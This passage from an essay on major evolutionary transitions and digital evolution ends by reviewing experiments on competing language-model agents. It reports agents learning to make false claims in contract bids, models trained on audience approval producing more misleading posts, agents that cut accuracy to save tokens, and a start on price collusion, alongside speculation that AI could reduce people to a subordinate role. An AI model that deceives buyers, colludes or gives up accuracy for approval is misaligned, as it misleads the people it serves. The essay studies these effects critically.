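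| Colonies such as those of ants and termites | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pairs of species that cannot reproduce apart | No | No | Yes |

All three lists are short for a history of about 3.5 billion years. According to *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting*, multicellularity evolved at least 25 times, first in bacteria more than 2.2 billion years ago. But Szathmáry notes that it led to spectacular forms only in plants, animals and fungi. Complex cells seem to have evolved just once, and their oldest known fossils are about 1.65 billion years old, so life may have existed for nearly 2 billion years without them.

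Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that rare events are not necessarily unlikely. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago, independently of the ancestors of plants, and has only three known photosynthetic species. If it had evolved a billion years ago and then died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly not know that plastids had evolved twice. The first group to make a transition may also outcompete any later group that begins the same one, in which case competition would be one reason transitions are rare.

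### Why parts cooperate

Cooperation is vulnerable to cheats, individuals that benefit from others' help without giving any. Cheats save the resources that helping would take, so they tend to spread within a group even when they harm it.

Relatedness can prevent this, because an individual can pass on its genes by helping relatives that carry the same ones. Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, gives the condition for selection to favour such help:

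rB − C > 0

C is what the helper loses, B is what the recipient gains, and r is how closely they are related, from 0 for strangers to 1 for clones. Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can raise three more. Full sisters have an r of 1/2, so rB − C is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and helping spreads. Half-sisters have an r of 1/4, so rB − C is 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and helping dies out.

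A transition also requires the helper's interests to match the group's. For example, a young termite might have a choice between raising four offspring of its own and helping its parents raise extra siblings. If its parents mate only with each other for life, a sibling is as closely related to it as its own offspring would be. The termite then spreads the most copies of its genes when the group raises the most young, so it should help if that adds at least five siblings. If its mother takes a new mate for each brood, the extra young are half-siblings, and it should help only if that adds more than eight. If helping would add six half-siblings, the group would raise more young with the termite's help, but the termite would spread more copies of its genes by leaving.

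The history of life fits this reasoning. West and colleagues report that insect colonies with sterile workers evolved only where mothers mated with one male for life or reproduced asexually. Many birds and mammals with several mates help raise each other's young, but none of these species has evolved sterile workers. Similarly, bodies whose cells cannot live independently evolved only where daughter cells stayed attached after dividing. Slime mould cells, which live separately and crawl together when conditions are harsh, have never evolved to form permanent bodies.

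Most animals and plants also pass through a single-cell bottleneck, a stage such as a fertilised egg when the whole organism is one cell. If each new body began with 100 cells and one was a cheat, the cheat could multiply by exploiting the other 99. But when a body grows from a single cheat, all its cells are cheats, so there are no cooperating cells to exploit and the body competes poorly with others.

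Once a group has formed, its members can specialise. Selection favours specialisation when doubling the effort put into a task more than doubles the return. Suppose two cells each divide one unit of effort between feeding and swimming, and a cell's return on a task is the square of its effort. Two generalists that split their effort evenly get a combined return of 0.5 on each task (2 × 0.5²), while two specialists, one for each task, get 1 on each. Some bacteria specialise because two tasks interfere. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen, so different cells do the two jobs.

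Specialists may then lose the ability to live alone. Queens of the higher termites cannot rear young without workers, and the workers cannot reproduce. West and colleagues say that hardly anyone has studied why such abilities disappear, though the Black Queen hypothesis is one possible explanation.

Groups can also police cheats. Honeybee workers destroy eggs laid by other workers, so efficiently that workers gain almost nothing by laying. In *Melipona* bees, 5% to 14% of individuals compete to become queens, which wastes labour. West and colleagues think policing mattered less than relatedness in most transitions within a species, because the benefit of extra policing levels off before cheating disappears. Partners from different species are not related, but their interests can still match. For example, a bacterium that passes only from a host to its offspring can spread only if the host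 reproduces.

Competition between groups has built larger individuals mainly where competition within the groups had almost stopped. This is a reason to doubt that unrestricted competition would do the same.

### Snowflake yeast

Biologists have watched the first steps towards a multicellular body in the laboratory. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) began with brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the yeast settle and started the next culture only from what had sunk to the bottom, which favoured clumps because they sink faster than single cells. After two months, all ten flasks contained snowflake-shaped clusters of hundreds of cells, according to Zimmer's *watching bodies evolve*. Some cells had also begun to die early, which created weak points where a branch could break off and grow into a new snowflake.

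The snowflakes form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, and *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this to the loss of a single gene. Each branch grows from one cell at its base, so the cluster it founds usually consists of clones. The yeast therefore had a bottleneck from the start, without evolving any defence against cheats. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, a second yeast species, separated from the first by about 100 million years of evolution, formed clusters in all ten populations within about 70 generations.

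In *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity*, Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues (2023) reported a much longer experiment with 15 populations of yeast that already formed snowflakes. Five populations could not use oxygen, five had to use it, and five could grow with or without it. After 600 daily rounds of selection, or about 3,000 generations, all five populations that could not use oxygen had evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. The clusters' average radius had grown from 16 to 434 micrometres, a 20,000-fold increase in volume, and their average number of cells from about 100 to about 450,000. The other ten populations stayed microscopic, probably because their cells were competing for scarce oxygen.

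Bigger clusters had to be tougher, or they would have broken apart. The cells became longer and thinner, which at first reduced crowding inside the cluster. Later the branches became so entangled that a cluster held together even when links between cells snapped. The snowflakes started out weaker than gelatin and evolved to be as tough as wood. To check that separate clusters were not just sticking together, Bozdag and colleagues grew red and green versions of the yeast in the same culture. Each of the 70 clusters they examined was a single colour.

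These experiments show that the first step can be quick when size is an advantage. But this was a breeder setting, because the researchers chose to select for size and did so every day. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that settling does not represent any particular pressure in nature. The yeast also gained a level of nesting but few new kinds of parts, since cells near the surface of the large clusters are much the same size and shape as those deep inside.

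### Cancer

The cells of a body can still evolve by natural selection. If a mutation makes a cell ignore the signals to stop dividing, its descendants multiply at the expense of other cells and may form a tumour. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey uses cancer to illustrate how selection at different levels can conflict. Selection among animals favours bodies that suppress tumours, even though selection among cells favours their growth.

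Ordinary tumours die with the body and leave no descendants, because the next generation starts from a fertilised egg. This single-cell bottleneck limits the damage to one lifetime but doesn't prevent it. A few cancers have escaped this limit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey describes contagious tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Their cells pass from one animal to another, so the tumours outlive the animal they came from and have in effect become parasites. A cooperating whole can produce its own exploiters, so keeping outsiders away is not enough to protect it.

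Rainey also describes experiments in which cheats, instead of destroying the group, became its means of reproduction. Mutant bacteria that exploited simple groups came to act rather like eggs, but only under particular ecological conditions.

### What happens to the parts

The parts of a larger whole often become simpler, as McShea found in the cells of animals and land plants. Mitochondria are another example. They descend from free-living bacteria but have lost most of their genes and cannot reproduce outside the cell.

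When cells formed animals, this loss of parts probably destroyed nothing of value. Few people think a free-living cell has experiences, whereas many animals can enjoy their lives. But suppose a thousand agents with worthwhile experiences became specialised parts of one larger system, and each lost whatever had made it conscious because the system had no use for it. The system might be more capable than any of them had been, but the change would be for the better only if the system had experiences of its own that made up for the ones the agents lost.

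We cannot assume that a larger cooperating whole would feel anything. Few people suppose that an ant colony does, even though it is made up of animals. Bostrom makes the same point about companies and states.

Human societies show that large-scale cooperation need not simplify the people who take part. West and colleagues deny that societies are individuals, because people can still reproduce outside them and conflict within them remains strong. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, adds that societies rarely produce offspring societies, and quotes a more recent article by McShea, who thinks selection among societies probably works mainly through some lasting longer or growing larger than others. McShea also finds little evidence that people have lost parts, and notes that their specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible. Unlike a liver cell,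 which does not become a neuron, a person can retrain for a different occupation.

### People and AI as one individual

Rainey argues in his 2023 paper that a transition joining people to AI would be easy to start. If the law required everyone to have an AI device, and required parents to copy its contents onto their children's devices, children would inherit both their parents' genes and an AI shaped by a parent's use of it. Pairs of person and AI that did well would leave more pairs like themselves, so selection would act on the two together and make each depend more on the other. Rainey thinks AI differs from a tool like a hammer, which can also pass from parent to child and affect how its owner fares, because AI learns from its user and responds.

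In this scheme the law is a scaffold, Rainey's term for outside conditions that make a group reproduce as a unit before it can do so unaided. He illustrates this with red and green bacteria growing together in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to an equal mixture and used each to start two new ones. After 35 rounds, the communities were still mixed. When the experimenters chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria took over every community.

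Selection on pairs of people and AIs would be much slower. If people with one type of AI had 10% more children than everyone else, that type would take about 48 generations, or more than a thousand years, to go from 1% of the population to half. A company can replace its AI on every device in far less time, and children can install systems their parents never used. Either would weaken the resemblance between parent and child that selection requires.

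In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that people and AI could come to function as one individual as they grow more interdependent. In his 2026 paper, Rainey considers a potentially quicker route through companies, which compete but seldom reproduce. If a company stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in an AI system, someone could copy the system, recruit new staff and start a similar company. Companies whose AI systems were copied most reliably would spread, and these companies would probably select and keep people who followed the AI's routines.

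Rainey thinks people might not be in charge of the result. When complex cells evolved, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondria, which supply its energy. He sees nothing in evolutionary theory that guarantees people the controlling role just because they made the AI. They might become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate. Life would have gained another level of organisation, but the people inside it could be much worse off.

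### Merged minds

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge suggested that AIs could merge with one another. He argued that no ancient empire conquered the world, even though each conquest supplied soldiers for the next, because large empires are hard to coordinate. A pharaoh has to send a general to conquer new land, and the general may make himself pharaoh. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Without these limits on coordination, minds might grow far larger than any today, as organisms did when cells formed bodies.

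Distance would still limit them, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Millidge estimates that a mind the size of the Earth could think at roughly human speed, while one spread around the Sun might have one thought every few minutes. A part sent to another star would have to run by itself for years between messages, and its goals might drift from those of the rest.

He calls these ideas speculative and is unsure whether the mergers would last. Minds might join for some purpose and then separate, as the cells of slime moulds do. A lasting merger would also face what he calls "mind cancer", in which some of the minds inside the larger one start to copy themselves for their own benefit.

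Copied AIs would easily meet some of the conditions for a transition. The copies are as alike as clones, and a developer can start a whole team from one tested copy, which works like a single-cell bottleneck. The copies can divide work by following different instructions. They might also be able to read each other's internal states, as Millidge suggests, which would make cheats easier to catch.

Agents with identical code can still have conflicting interests. Hamilton's rule depends on whether individuals share the inherited differences that selection acts on. If many agents run on the same model, and people copy the instructions and memories of whichever agent earns the most, then agents with different instructions are rivals. Copies that keep learning would also become different from one another. Restarting them all from one file would make them alike again, but they would lose what they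 had learned.

Mutual dependence may be harder still to achieve. A termite worker cannot regain the ability to reproduce, but a specialised agent may keep the whole model it started from, which anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run on its own. Merged minds might also grow without reproducing, and McShea thinks that only selection through reproduction creates the complex adaptations of a true higher-level individual. If one mind absorbed all its rivals, as Millidge thinks possible, selection between wholes would end, though selection among its parts could continue.

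## Do evolving computer programs keep becoming more complex?

Researchers can run evolution in a computer as often as they like and record every birth and mutation, which they can't do with the history of life. The evolving programs are far simpler than AI agents, but they meet Lewontin's conditions, and in some experiments nobody chooses which programs survive.

### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the earliest such systems, Tierra, which he describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Short programs copy themselves inside a virtual computer. They compete for memory, which holds about 60,000 instructions, and for processor time, which the system gives to each program in turn in small slices. Once the memory is 80% full, the system starts deleting programs, beginning with those that are old or make many errors. The programs mutate through random changes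 to their code. A program cannot overwrite another's memory, but it can read and run the code there.

Ray started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Parasites soon appeared. A one-bit mutation could make a program mistake a marker near its middle for its end, so that it produced offspring of only 45 instructions. These lacked the code for copying, but they multiplied by running their neighbours' copying code. An arms race followed over about a billion executed instructions:

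1. Hosts of 79 instructions that resisted the parasites took over.
2. Parasites of 51 instructions got past this resistance.
3. Hyper-parasites, which exploit parasites, evolved. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, it ended up copying the hyper-parasite instead of itself. The parasites died out.
4. Social programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to similar programs.
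5. Cheats of 27 instructions settled between the social programs and captured their processor time.

Ray had not programmed any of these relationships, so Tierra is good evidence that competition alone can produce new ways of living. Parasites also preserved variety. When Ray let 20 sizes of host compete without mutation, only 8 survived, but 15 survived when a parasite was present.

However, many of the new programs were shorter than the ancestor. In runs that favoured small programs, the shortest had only 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to copy itself, compared with the ancestor's 839. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. Like Spiegelman's RNA, these programs became better at multiplying by losing parts.

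This shrinkage depended on how Ray allocated processor time. Equal slices of time favour short programs, which need fewer steps to reproduce. When he made the slices proportional to length, so that size gave no advantage, most programs stayed near 80 instructions for at least 178 million steps. They then jumped to between 400 and 800 within one or two million steps and had not moved beyond that range when the runs ended. When he favoured large programs, they usually stopped growing in the upper hundreds of instructions, though in one run they passed 23,000.

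Length is a poor guide to complexity here. One program of 36 instructions evolved loop unrolling, a technique that human programmers also use. It copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop, so it spent less time checking whether it had finished. Ray considered its method much more complex than the ancestor's, although the program was less than half as long.

### Avida

Tierra rewards programs only for reproducing. In Avida, a later system, programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers. Richard Lenski, who also ran the long *E. coli* experiment, used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003), programs were rewarded for nine functions. They had to build all of them from one basic operation, NAND, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise.

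The hardest function, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they match. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. Performing a function that needed *n* NAND operations multiplied a program's processor time by 2<sup>n</sup>, so the simplest functions doubled it and EQU multiplied it by 32. A program that performed all nine functions would get about 34 million (2<sup>25</sup>) times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performed none.

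The ancestor could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. Whether its descendants evolved EQU depended on which simpler functions also earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed despite trying more variants than those with all nine rewards, an average of about 21 million each compared with 12 million. They had no simpler functions to build on, although no particular simpler function was essential.

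Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of the 111 steps, 45 were helpful, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The step just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed that mutation.

The experiment shows that natural selection can build a complex function out of simpler ones. But the researchers chose the functions and set the rewards, so the experiment resembles selective breeding, even though the programs copied themselves. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. That is a good reply to someone who doubts that eyes could evolve, but it leaves open whether an environment that nobody designed would reward a similar series of steps. Also, a program that performed all nine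 functions had no further rewards to earn.

### Parasites that make their hosts more complex

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, removed the extra rewards for harder functions such as EQU. In their version of Avida, a host could live by performing any one of the nine functions. They then added parasites. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function, and the parasite then took 80% of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

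A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites did not perform. But parasites kept their old functions when they gained new ones, and often performed four or five. Switching back and forth between a few simple functions therefore remained dangerous, and hosts did better with harder ones. Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by keeping only one mutant host and one mutant parasite at each step, so that a varied population of parasites could not build up. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

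Although parasites kept the hosts more complex than they would otherwise have been, the hosts' complexity did not rise indefinitely. In populations that started with hosts that already performed EQU, complexity fell to about the level that the other infected populations had risen to. The hosts also gained no new resources from the harder functions. Most still performed only one function at a time, so they had hardly become more complex when measured by the number of functions each performed.

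### Polyworld

Polyworld is an artificial world whose inhabitants see, move, eat, fight and mate under the control of small neural networks. Their genes determine the networks' layout. In *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011), Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns used Polyworld to compare evolution with and without selection. They ran the world ten times and recorded every birth and death. They then repeated each run with births and deaths at the same moments, but chose at random which inhabitants reproduced and which died. The paired runs had the same population sizes and similar amounts of mutation, so any consistent difference between them should come from selection.

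They measured the complexity of each network's activity with this formula:

C(X) = H(X) − Σ H(x<sub>i</sub> | X − x<sub>i</sub>)

H(X) is how unpredictable the whole network is, in bits. Each term in the sum is how unpredictable one neuron is once the states of all the others are known. Suppose a network has three neurons that are each on half the time. If they are independent, C is 3 − 3 = 0. If all three always match, C is 1 − 0 = 1. If two are independent and the third is on exactly when those two differ, C is 2 − 0 = 2. The measure is highest when neurons do different things but still depend on one another.

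For about the first 4,000 time steps, complexity rose faster with selection than without it, so selection was driving the early rise. Complexity then levelled off in the populations under selection but kept drifting upwards in those without it, which had overtaken them by about step 7,000 and stayed ahead until the runs ended at step 30,000. Yaeger and colleagues think the populations under selection had evolved behaviour that was "good enough", after which most changes to the networks did harm. The first inhabitants could not sustain their numbers, so the early rise was probably part of evolving the ability to survive. In three of the ten runs, complexity rose again late in the run, apparently because a better strategy had evolved.

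Other simulations also suggest that complexity rises as far as a task requires. In *The Minimal Complexity of Adapting Agents Increases with Fitness*, Joshi, Tononi and Koch (2013) evolved the brains of simple creatures that had to cross a maze quickly. The fitter the creatures were, the higher the minimum complexity of their brains. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved virtual bodies for movement and found that they became more complex than chance would predict. When complexity carried a penalty, bodies became more complex in complex environments than in a simple one. If this is right, complexity will keep growing only while the environment keeps getting more demanding.

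### How to measure open-endedness

A population whose complexity has levelled off by one measure might still be changing in other ways. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents, points out that researchers usually have to decide in advance what to measure, although an open-ended system may produce unexpected kinds of novelty. Researchers therefore often use several measures together, such as the MODES collection (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), which López-Díaz and colleagues describe.

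Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, uses three measures in a simulation of the same name:

- Activity is the share of genetic changes that last more than 500 generations. Evolution counts as sustained if this is at least 10%.
- Complexity depends on how far a computer can compress a record of the agents' behaviour. It has to keep rising for evolution to count as open-ended.
- Novelty depends on how closely the agents' traits crowd together.

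Compression has a known weakness as a measure of complexity, which is that random noise scores as highly complex because it is very hard to compress. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by multiplying a pattern's variety by its compressibility. The result is close to zero for a blank screen, which has no variety, and for noise, which cannot be compressed.

None of these measures shows whether agents are getting better at anything. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, propose measuring useful information instead. This is the minimum information an agent needs about its environment to choose an action that earns a given average reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that this minimum grows in proportion to time. With 1,000 possible actions, the minimum can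 never exceed about 10 bits, because 10 bits can identify any one of them. Learning in that environment must therefore eventually stop being open-ended, however large the rewards are. The definition covers a single agent with a known reward, so it does not yet apply to a population with no known reward.

### Why growth stalls

Sharma designed Genesis to find out what evolution needs when nobody scores the agents. In the first experiment, 512 agents lived on a grid of reacting chemicals, and offspring survived only if they could meet energy needs that rose with genome length. Evolution stayed active in 7 of 12 runs, but complexity levelled off in all seven, at 140 to 155 on Sharma's scale.

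Sharma tested whether agents would become more complex if they could change their surroundings, by letting them release a lasting chemical. In a control, the agents used the energy needed to release the chemical, but none came out. After 20 runs of 50,000 generations each, complexity had not grown in either version. The chemical built up as intended, but the agents' behaviour did not change in response.

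Even the sustained activity depended on two systems in the software. One cut back lineages that became too dominant and reintroduced old genomes when novelty fell too low. The other eased or tightened the conditions for survival to keep the population alive. When Sharma switched off either system, more than 90% of runs failed.

In April 2026, Berdica and colleagues had a similar experience with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to the state of their neighbours. In each of their worlds, several neural networks compete for territory. Without carefully chosen settings, the worlds often froze, dissolved into noise or fell under the control of one network. The researchers therefore ran 30 worlds side by side, scored each by how much it differed from the others and from earlier worlds, and regularly replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of the highest-scoring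 worlds.

This produced spirals, moving blobs and clusters that sent copies of themselves to settle distant areas. But competition for territory did not produce these patterns by itself, because the selection for novelty came from outside the worlds. And although new patterns kept appearing, the worlds' average complexity stayed fairly steady.

A larger world can also help. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents with no goals or rewards. The agents needed water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. In one world with a beach, agents without a compass wandered inland and died, leaving their biomass there. The population in the water gradually ran out of biomass and went extinct. When agents had a compass, some evolved to walk inland, collect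 the biomass and return to the water.

This behaviour appeared in every run in the larger worlds but less reliably in small ones, where populations were also more likely to die out. Agents that could see evolved to find food more efficiently, and about 75% of their attacks were fatal. Useful behaviour was more likely to evolve in larger worlds, but this did not show that improvement would continue. In the compass run that Bejjani and colleagues describe in detail, agents had cleared the beach by step 200,000, and the population then stayed largely stable until step 2,000,000. The agents' neural networks were also fixed in size, so evolution could adjust but not enlarge them.

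An arms race might seem less likely to stall, since every improvement gives rivals a new problem. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, tested this with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. Ray had thought Core War programs were unlikely to evolve, because nearly any random change breaks them. Kumar and colleagues got round this by having a language model write the changes. In each round, they evolved a new program to beat all the previous winners.

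Programs evolved against a single opponent were specialists, and each beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. With more rounds, the programs did better against a wide range of opponents, but those from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as if they were approaching one general-purpose strategy. The contest's design may partly explain this, because the latest winner is one of 10 opponents in round 10 but one of 100 in round 100, so the challenge changes less and less. If rivals kept replacing one another, the programs might keep evolving for longer, though they could also cycle through the same strategies.

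### Growth in function and growth in bulk

Even when growth continues, it may only be growth in size. Hash Chemistry is a family of models in which a formula gives every pattern an essentially arbitrary score, and higher-scoring patterns replace lower-scoring ones. With 1,000 kinds of cell, there are 1,000 patterns of one cell but a million ordered pairs, so a larger pattern with a better score nearly always exists. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, measure complexity by size and report that it grows without bound in some versions. The scores do not depend on anything the patterns can do, so this growth gives us little evidence about whether evolution would keep producing new abilities.

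In a version on a large grid, patterns could also enter a runaway phase in which the biggest dominated, partly because the model selects contestants by choosing occupied cells at random. A pattern of 100 cells is therefore 100 times as likely to enter a contest as a one-cell pattern, whatever its score.

More sophisticated measures of complexity can fail in the same way. When Yaeger and colleagues selected Polyworld's inhabitants directly for neural complexity, it rose to about three times the usual level, but the inhabitants mostly spun around. In *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, the complexity of evolved traits depended on the demands of selection, not the size of the network. To show that growth in complexity serves a function, researchers need to test what happens without it.

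*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) describes tests of this kind on a later version of Genesis. Sharma gave the agents genomes that could keep adding parts to a network, and protected new designs that would otherwise lose to established ones. Early results suggested that this combination could get past the ceiling. When the environments evolved too, networks grew from about 52 nodes to 467 over 5,000 generations, and the agents behaved in more varied ways and used energy more efficiently.

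In one test, Sharma limited the networks to 52 nodes. Evolution stagnated after 1,200 generations, so at least some of the growth was necessary. In another, Sharma removed connections from the 467-node network a few at a time. Performance held up until 80% were gone and collapsed at 90%. Sharma concludes that the network's functions were spread throughout it and that the growth was not bloat. But the second result could also mean that most of the connections were unnecessary, at least for the tasks in the test. Testing limits between 52 and 467 nodes would help show how much of the growth was useful.

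These tests also used a single random starting point, and a process that ran for 5,000 generations could still reach a ceiling later. In *Genesis*, which appeared the same month, Sharma writes that no experiment on the platform has yet met the stricter standard of open-ended growth. The most promising version also shielded new designs from full competition, and the unsupervised AI agents that the optimists envision might not shield one another this way.

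## What happens when language-model agents compete and are selected?

The evolving programs in those simulations started with very few abilities, but a language-model agent starts with everything its model learned in training, so competition among such agents might turn out differently. Experiments on this question have studied two easily confused processes, selection and learning. Selection changes a population because some agents leave copies and others disappear, whereas learning changes an individual agent and needs no copying.

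### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues published the cleanest test of selection in October 2026. Each of their markets had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the researchers deleted it and chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors. Claude then rewrote the parent's prompt "with variation", and a new agent started with the rewritten prompt.

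In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 units for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. The agents did not know about the prices or bankruptcy. They got no feedback and kept no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn or scheme.

Both markets were harsh at first. An agent that risked fines had to be right 80% of the time to break even, because one fine cancelled five payments. An agent that paid for tokens had to use at most 100 per answer. The first agents were right 37% of the time and used about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds in either market.

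Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times, along with a third condition that had no prices at all. These are the averages for the first and last rounds:

| Condition | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for each token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Selection in each market favored the trait that the market rewarded. But charging for tokens also destroyed accuracy, even though accuracy had no price in that market, because the model multiplies large numbers much better when it writes out its working. The prompts that survived the token charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. Biologists call these correlated traits, because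 selection on one also changes the other.

In the control condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose, reaching 67%. With only ten runs the rise was not statistically significant, but it might mean that Claude tends to add instructions to work carefully when it rewrites a prompt. Selection therefore may not explain the whole rise from 37% to 94% under fines. Final accuracy under fines was significantly higher than in the control, but token use was not. There is stronger evidence that selection lowered accuracy under the token charge, because accuracy there fell to 10% even though undirected change, if anything, raised it.

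Selection also reduced variety. Of the 20 founding agents in each run, an average of 6.7 still had descendants at the end of the control runs, compared with 5.1 under fines and 1.3 under the token charge. In eight of the ten token-charge runs, the whole final population descended from one founder. These populations had not finished adapting, because the average agent used 160 tokens and was still losing 60 units a round.

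Pilgrim and colleagues limit their claims. They tested one model on one kind of task, and their agents never traded or communicated. They compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness, which makes it closer to a breeder setting than to an ecosystem. The customers in the token market were also unusual because they paid for wrong answers as readily as for right ones. Customers who checked the answers would soon have gone elsewhere. But people often buy advice, summaries or research that they can't or don't check, and most real AI systems have to limit their token use.

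### Winning over an audience

Models can become less honest as a side effect in much the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. For each subject, 20 simulated people chose between two versions. They then trained each model on the versions that won. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

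This is learning, because nobody copied or removed any agents, though the training kept winning messages and discarded losing ones. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained version, minus 50%. The last column is the share of texts that another AI model flagged as misleading.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading texts |
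|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The false claims were often small. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist language in the campaign statements also rose from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

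The study's best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts. The rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 to 49 misleading posts in a test set of 1,024. In the sales task, each model made only about four more misleading pitches, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and education instead of by a biography. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. Competition for approval can make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model and on what the audience likes.

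The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou point out that training on real users might do less harm than training on simulated ones, since real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims.

### Deceptive bids

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of agents competing for a client's contract. Each agent had a private description of its true abilities, costs and limits, but the client saw only what the agents said about themselves. After a bidding session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. The study covered 50 contracts and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

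When the instructions did not mention deception, the revision raised GPT-5's win rate from 6% to 48% and that of the study's Qwen model from 8% to 44%. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition and is "evolutionarily stable", meaning that once a population has adopted it, no rival strategy can spread.

The data do not support that much. The models were already making false claims in 84% to 94% of sessions before any revision, so competition in the arena did not create the deception. It did make false claims more frequent, with the share of GPT-5's turns that contained one rising from 64% to 78%. The agents also revised their instructions only once, and there was no population in which a strategy could spread or resist invasion, so this too is learning rather than selection.

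It is also unclear whether deception won the contracts. Gemini won every time when it was steered towards truthful strategies, but the model that audited the bids still counted more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four from agents without this guidance. Those wins are therefore weak evidence about honesty. Tests on nine new contracts provide better evidence that deception helps. Qwen won all nine with instructions revised to deceive, but only 67% with instructions revised for honesty.

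Under the experiment's rules, the client could not check a claim, ask for references or refuse to hire a liar again, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation. The experiment is a fair model of a one-off sale to a gullible buyer, but it is less informative about markets in which buyers return.

### Price collusion

Sellers can also do better by competing less. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two GPT-5.2 agents a product each and told them to maximise profit. They could see each other's prices but could not communicate. After they had traded for 30 periods in each of four markets, another model read the records and gave both sellers strategic advice. Tian repeated this three times.

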